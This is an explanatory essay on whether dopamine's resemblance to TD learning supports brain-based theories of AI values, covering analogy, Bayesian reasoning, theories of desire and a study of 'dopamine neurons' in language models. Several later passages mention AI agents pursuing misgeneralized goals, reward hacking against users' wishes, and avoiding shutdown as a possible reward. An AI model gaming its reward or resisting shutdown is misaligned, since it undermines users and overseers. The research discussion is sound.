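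Liu and colleagues' results include an exception. Llama was first trained with SFT on only Republican answers, then trained on only Democratic answers. It became Democratic when the second stage used SFT or DPO, but remained Republican when it used GRPO. The second-stage data was equally one-sided in all three cases, so the algorithm determined which side the model ended up on. The Republican leaning still came from data, but from the first stage.

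The algorithm can also determine the direction when people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that common methods of learning from human preferences correspond to different voting systems. Suppose three people rank answer A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third. Each person compares every pair:

| Comparison | Result |
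|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–0 |

If nothing holds a model near its starting point, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to give the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, as in the Borda voting system. B wins 7 out of 10 and A wins 6, so the model learns to give answer B. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model toward an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no rival beats on average. A beats both of the others, so a model trained this way on the same people's comparisons learns to give answer A.

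In this theoretical setting, DPO gives the same result as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually uses PPO. The large differences that Bhatia and colleagues found between DPO and PPO may therefore have arisen because training changed one model more than the other, rather than because the algorithms have different objectives.

The calculations at the beginning are exceptions too, because changing a learner's patience or its response to bad surprises can turn an attractive option into one to avoid. Still, all of these rules work with what rewards, examples and earlier training supply. A different discount factor can't make a learner seek juice if no reward has ever come from juice, anything like it, or anything it leads to. Differences in the strength of values can still matter a great deal. Two AI assistants might both favor honesty and pleasing the user, but behave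 very differently when they have to choose between the two.

Both language-model studies are also only thin evidence about values. Liu and colleagues recorded which numbered option a model rated most likely, and Bhatia and colleagues classified short written answers. Neither study tested whether a model would act on its opinions or give anything up for them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, changes in political, educational or religious leaning were not consistently accompanied by changes on standard tests of social bias, so a survey score may not predict even closely related behavior.

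Neither study compared TD learning with another rule. PPO usually uses value estimates and TD errors, while DPO and SimPO don't, but these algorithms also differ in many other ways. For a direct test, researchers could train two agents with the same network, rewards and experience, using TD learning for one and a rule without value estimates for the other. They could then offer both agents unfamiliar objects, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents, and see whether the agents choose differently.

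## Do brain-based theories of AI values gain support from the match?

Without a direct comparison of that kind, anyone who cites the match in support of a brain-based theory is arguing by analogy. The argument is that brains and some AI systems learn by similar rules, and people come to care about friends and fairness, so AI systems may acquire values in a similar way. Its strength depends on how much learning from TD errors contributes to people caring about such things.

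### When an analogy supports its conclusion

Two things can be similar in one way without that similarity supporting any further conclusion about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as" works logically much like "is congruent with". If one swan has the same color as a second, and the second has the same color as a third, then the first has the same color as the third, and the same holds for congruent line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do, because the logical similarity has nothing to do with why swans gather.

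In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to detect this fault, which is to put the two subjects side by side in a table. Similarities run across the table, while causes and effects within each subject run down it. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the feature someone wants to infer has a causal connection with the known similarities. A table for brains and AI might look like this:

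| | Human brain | AI system that uses TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Close to TD learning | TD learning |
| What brings reward | Food, warmth, company and other things that innate circuits detect | Whatever the developers choose |
| Experience | A human childhood and adult life | Games, simulations or other tasks |
| Values | Friends, fairness, football clubs | Unknown |

Someone who argues from the match infers that because brains and AI systems have similar learning rules, they will form similar values. In people, the learning rule probably does help to produce values. For example, a friend's smile reinforces telling a joke. But the smile is rewarding because of innate circuitry, and an AI system has nothing like that circuitry unless somebody builds it.

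Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its color and crooked path. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they did electricity. Franklin knew of no cause that linked the twelve features to this attraction, but they had gone together in every case he could check. A defender of brain-based theories can't argue the same way from TD learning to human-like values, because the two don't go together. Systems that learn from TD errors have come to pursue fruit juice, Atari scores and the far end of a video game level.

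Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows connections other than causes. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarity and the feature to be inferred. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it. The difference in rewards is critical because human values depend on what people find rewarding.

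The same analogy can support a more modest conclusion, that an AI system that uses TD learning will come to treat reliable signs of reward as valuable. In animals, a positive error at a cue reinforces whatever led to the cue. The same should happen in the AI system, because the calculation works the same way for any reward. However, we could reach this conclusion from the mathematics without studying brains.

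For language models, even the similarity in the top row is doubtful, because they learn mostly by predicting text and some post-training algorithms don't use value estimates. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes writes that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are algorithms too different for anyone to extrapolate from one to the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case where an analogy would be conclusive, based on work by Davies and Russell in the 1980s. Suppose the value of a used car to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Two cars that match on all six must be worth the same, but they may be worth very different amounts if they match only on make. Knowing that a brain and an AI system share a learning rule is like knowing that two cars have the same make.

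Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule separates good analogies from bad ones. Anyone who uses the match therefore has to argue from the facts about brains and AI systems, including their rewards.

### How much the match can raise a theory's probability

An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation, or it can make the idea more probable. The match clearly does the first. When brains and AI systems have something this specific in common, it is sensible to look to the brain for ideas about AI. To make a theory more probable, the match would have to be more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

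P(T given M) = P(M given T) × P(T) / [P(M given T) × P(T) + P(M given not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose someone initially gives a brain-based theory a probability of 0.3 and thinks that, if it is true, dopamine had a 0.8 chance of matching the AI learning rule. If the chance is also 0.8 under rival theories, the new probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3, so the match gives the theory no support. If the chance under the rivals is only 0.6, the probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 0.36.

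| Chance of the match if a rival theory is true | New probability of the brain-based theory |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |

The match would therefore make much difference only if it were quite surprising under rival theories, and it isn't under the obvious ones. Miller thinks evolution has specified human values in more detail than shard theory allows, but an innate concern for fairness could produce the same dopamine signals as an innate liking for sugar. Others expect AI systems to get their values mainly by imitating human text. That claim is about training data and gives no reason to expect a monkey's neurons to behave differently. Someone who expects AI goals to be unpredictable because of how networks generalize can accept the match too, since agents in mazes and video games can learn from TD errors and still acquire the wrong goal.

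A rival theory of AI values could start from ANCCR, which holds that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The match would be less likely under that rival. But Jeong and colleagues proposed ANCCR to explain learning in animals, not the values of AI systems.

The match also doesn't favor one of the main brain-based theories over another. Pope hopes that AI can form values much as people do, while Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have non-human motives by default. Dopamine's resemblance to a TD error is about equally likely on both views.

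A reader could also count the match twice. Schultz and colleagues published their paper in 1997, about 25 years before shard theory appeared, and the people who developed these theories already knew about reinforcement learning in the brain. A reader who finds shard theory plausible partly because it fits what neuroscientists know has already included the match in the starting figure of 0.3. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of old evidence.

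### What Byrnes's theory needs from dopamine

One way to test how much a theory depends on the match is to suppose that dopamine neurons don't signal TD errors and check which of the theory's claims would have to be dropped. Byrnes came close to doing this himself in 2021, when he argued in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that no part of the brain literally does TD learning.

Byrnes based this on a model by O'Reilly and colleagues. He proposed that a circuit learns to predict only the reward arriving in the next moment, perhaps the next second, and that dopamine signals how far off the prediction was. The system can look like TD learning in many experiments, although nothing in it estimates the sum of future rewards. One of his reasons was that a monkey's response to the light grows faster during training than its response to the juice shrinks, whereas he thought TD learning would make the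 two change at the same rate. Another was that people are poor at adding up pleasure and pain over time, and tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

In the same post, Byrnes already raises his central concern about brain-like AI, that developers will copy the brain's learning algorithm before they understand its social drives. He raised it while rejecting TD learning as a description of the brain.

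He has since abandoned much of that post's neuroscience. A note from January 2023 says it contains important errors, and in a later comment Byrnes called his account of the prediction error "very strange" and could not remember why he had believed it. His more recent account is in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, which he last revised in July 2024. It describes circuits closely related to TD learning, with one possible difference. Leaving out discounting, ordinary TD learning moves each estimate toward

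r + V(s′)

In what Byrnes calls the "switch" version, the estimate moves toward the reward r if an innate circuit detects something important, and otherwise toward V(s′), the estimated value of the next state. This version predicts only the next reward, rather than the sum of all future rewards that the ordinary version predicts.

The difference can change what a learner prefers. Suppose one path leads to a reward of 1 and then 3, while another leads to a single reward of 2. An ordinary TD learner values the paths at 4 and 2 and takes the first, while a learner using the switch version values them at 1 and 2 and takes the second. In a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two versions agree.

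Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the switch version. He says a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, and that five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. But he doesn't think the choice matters much overall. Each version can imitate the other if the reward function can depend on the current value estimate, and both need something to determine what counts as a reward.

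Besides the example of MuZero with a reward of zero, Byrnes has other arguments for tracing all human desires to innate circuitry. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, social behavior, or aggression. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's principle that facts alone don't imply what ought to be, and argues that a cortex that only learned to predict its senses would have no basis for wanting anything. This last argument is weaker than the others, because a physical process could cause a desire without deducing it from anything.

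None of these arguments requires dopamine to carry a TD error. Byrnes's theory needs some signal to train the Thought Assessors, the circuits that predict the innate responses a thought will lead to. He proposes that dopamine is this signal, but leaves open whether it carries the correct answer or the error. If dopamine played no part in learning, he would have to find another signal and revise much of his proposed anatomy. The experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts caused rats to learn therefore matter more to his theory than the exact formula.

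### Does shard theory describe human learning?

Shard theory would survive without the match in much the same way. It depends on innate rewards strengthening the thoughts and actions that led to them, but Pope and Turner left open exactly how the brain does this and suspected that its basic method was fairly crude. Thorndike found evidence of this strengthening by watching cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, decades before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron. Psychologists would lose a convenient explanation for learned reinforcers, such as the dog trainer's sound, but would still know from behavior that they exist.

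More seriously, the match supports only part of shard theory's account of people. Critics object that the theory relies too heavily on conditioning, in which rewards change how an animal responds to its surroundings. People can also remember facts and events, reason about them and make plans. Conditioning also doesn't always involve a concept. A child might reach for a juice box out of habit without ever having formed the idea of juice that the "juice shard" is supposed to contain.

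Research on attention gives some support to both sides. In 2016 Anderson and colleagues had people search for colored circles, some of which earned them money. People became quicker to notice the colors that had earned them money, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine. Shard theory can easily explain this. But people can also make themselves concentrate on a dull lecture, and the brain seems to use a partly separate network for this deliberate attention.

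Shard theorists can answer that a dieter who leaves the juice alone has a health shard that outweighs the juice shard. This might be true, but it explains little unless the theory can predict which shard will be stronger. Without that prediction, theorists can attribute any decision to a stronger shard after the fact, so no decision could be evidence against the theory.

Critics also question the claim that a learner's values depend relatively little on its brain's structure. A dog that had the same experiences as a person would presumably still end up with different values. Defenders reply that brain structure affects values mainly by determining what the learner finds rewarding and what it can learn. A dog finds different foods rewarding and can't learn to value books because it can't learn to read. If this reply is right, learners that share a learning rule could still form very different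 values.

Most of the dopamine evidence comes from studies of conditioning, where shard theory and its critics largely agree, so it can't settle their disagreement about people. Shard theory might describe simple reinforcement-learning agents well, and better than it describes humans, who also choose explicit goals. The evidence for that would have to come from the agents themselves.

### What the theories can inherit

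The match supports some claims about how an AI system might store and update what it has learned. If a system uses TD learning, the steps toward a goal can remain attractive after the goal loses its value, as they did for Parkinson and colleagues' rats. A brain-based theory can reasonably predict that some AI systems will keep pursuing outdated subgoals. A system that also plans ahead might detect the goal's loss of value sooner. This prediction is about how long values last, and it could hold for an AI system with any goal.

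The match may also be a reason to expect more useful ideas from neuroscience. If one idea from AI has turned up in the brain, perhaps the brain contains others that AI could use. For example, Asterisk describes Marblestone's proposal, first made in 2016, that evolution has given the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument from physics, where one kind of mathematical analogy has often worked even though nobody knows why. Past success may justify trying again, but someone has to decide which new attempts resemble the ones that worked. With dopamine, the algorithm came first, and neuroscientists later recognized it in their recordings. Marblestone hopes instead to discover reward functions that nobody has written down, which is a different and probably harder task.

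### Could the match show that an AI has desires?

The match might also bear on whether an AI system wants anything at all. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) distinguishes three main theories of what a desire essentially is: something that leads to action, something connected with pleasure, or something that makes us open to reward-based learning.

Timothy Schroeder defends a theory of the third kind. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory relies on a reward signal in the brain that can occur without pleasure. Roughly, someone wants their team to win if representing a win helps produce that signal. They will usually also feel pleased when the team wins and do things to help it, but these are effects of the desire.

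If Schroeder is right, the match matters a good deal, because dopamine is a plausible candidate for the learning signal in his theory, and an AI system that uses TD learning has a signal of the same form. But what the system wants would still depend on which events it represents as rewarding.

Existing systems may not qualify. DQN receives its reward from other software, so it doesn't have to represent the game's score to get that reward. On a strict reading, DQN therefore doesn't want points, though on a looser reading it might want the game states to which it assigns high value, because its own estimates also contribute to the TD error. A language model receives no learning signal after training, so the theory might imply that it has no desires when people use it, however persistently it works on a task.

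Many philosophers would treat that as a reason to reject the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire calls the action-based theory the most widely held. On that view, wanting tea is just being disposed to get some, and the same standard would apply to a machine whatever learning rule had trained it. The match is therefore evidence about desires only for someone who already accepts a learning-based theory.

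### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report that a small share of a language model's "neurons" carry information about TD errors, and they call these "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain. A neuron here is one number in the long list that represents the text so far at a given layer.

They had models solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They divided each solution into paragraphs. At the end of every paragraph, they had the model complete the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the value of that point. The TD error for a paragraph was

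δ = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before the paragraph)

With γ at 1, a paragraph that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75 has an error of +0.5. Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict these errors from the model's neurons. They used only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. The probe worked about as well with only a tiny fraction of the neurons. One of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

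The researchers also looked for "value neurons", which help predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will get a problem right. They switched off the top 1 percent of these neurons in one layer at a time. Across the four layers they tested, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. In a test on one layer, switching off the value neurons had little effect on the model's ability to recall facts.

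Xu and colleagues call the evidence from these interventions preliminary. Another probe might pick out different neurons, and the chosen ones may include neurons with unusually large values, so intervening on them could damage the model's reasoning for unrelated reasons. The dopamine probe was still useful for choosing among four possible continuations after each paragraph. Three models averaged 72.3 percent with it, compared with 67.3 percent with the best alternative method.

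The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. In rats, artificial dopamine bursts caused learning. The language models' weights didn't change while they solved the problems, and the experiments didn't test whether the signal causes learning in the models. The signal may only help a model track how well its solution is going.

We also can't tell from the signal whether a model wants to be right. Suppose the reward were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The value of every point in the solution would become 1 − V, and with γ at 1, every TD error would keep its size but change its sign, so the paragraph with an error of +0.5 would have an error of −0.5. A probe could predict the new errors from the same neurons by reversing its output, so the evidence from these neurons would fit a desire for wrong answers just as well. In these experiments, the researchers chose the reward, and the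 probe learned to predict the errors for that reward.

A closer match would make such signals more interesting. Suppose researchers found, without first choosing a reward, a signal that changed what an AI system learned. They could then test which events set it off, such as solving a problem, pleasing a user or avoiding a shutdown. This could help them discover what the system finds rewarding. They would still need to observe its behavior, since agents in CoinRun ran right through a wall that their value estimates had suggested was the goal.

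### Predictions that could support the theories directly

Brain-based theories would gain much more support from correct predictions that their rivals don't share. If a result has a probability of 0.8 under a theory and 0.2 under its rivals, observing it raises the theory's probability from 0.3 to about 0.63. The match raised it only to 0.36, even on the more favorable assumption.

Shard theory predicts that agents will usually come to want the things that brought them reward, not reward itself. Critics suggest that more capable agents will work out what produces their reward and pursue that instead. Researchers could test this by training agents to collect objects while a counter displays the reward, then offering them a new way to raise the counter without collecting anything. Shard theory predicts that most agents would keep collecting objects, even as they became more capable. However,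 collecting objects would always raise the counter in training, so an agent's choice might depend on which was easier to see. Repeating the test with displays of different sizes would help.

Shard theory and Byrnes's theory also make different predictions about early experience. Researchers could give identical agents the same reward function but different early environments, then let them keep learning in one shared environment. Byrnes would expect their preferences to converge eventually, while under shard theory the early differences could last. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept preferences from their first stage of training, which fits shard theory, but they stopped learning after the second stage. For a fair test, researchers would have to train the agents for much longer and make sure they kept trying alternatives.

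Byrnes's account of language models can also be tested. If their decent behavior comes mostly from imitating people, it should weaken as reinforcement learning supplies more of their abilities. Developers could train copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then check how often each copy ignores what users obviously want in order to get a higher score. Existing studies of reward hacking have mixed results, and most didn't vary the amount of training this way. If copies with more reinforcement learning clearly did this more often, that would support Byrnes's account of language models, but by his own argument it would be weak evidence about brain-like AI.

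The most direct test of his larger theory would be to build a small agent with Thought Assessors and a few innate social rewards. If the theory is right, this agent should come to care how other agents are doing, even in situations it never encountered in training, while a copy with the same learning rule but no social rewards should not. Researchers can already build the copy, but to build the first agent they would have to work out which innate rewards lead to sympathy.
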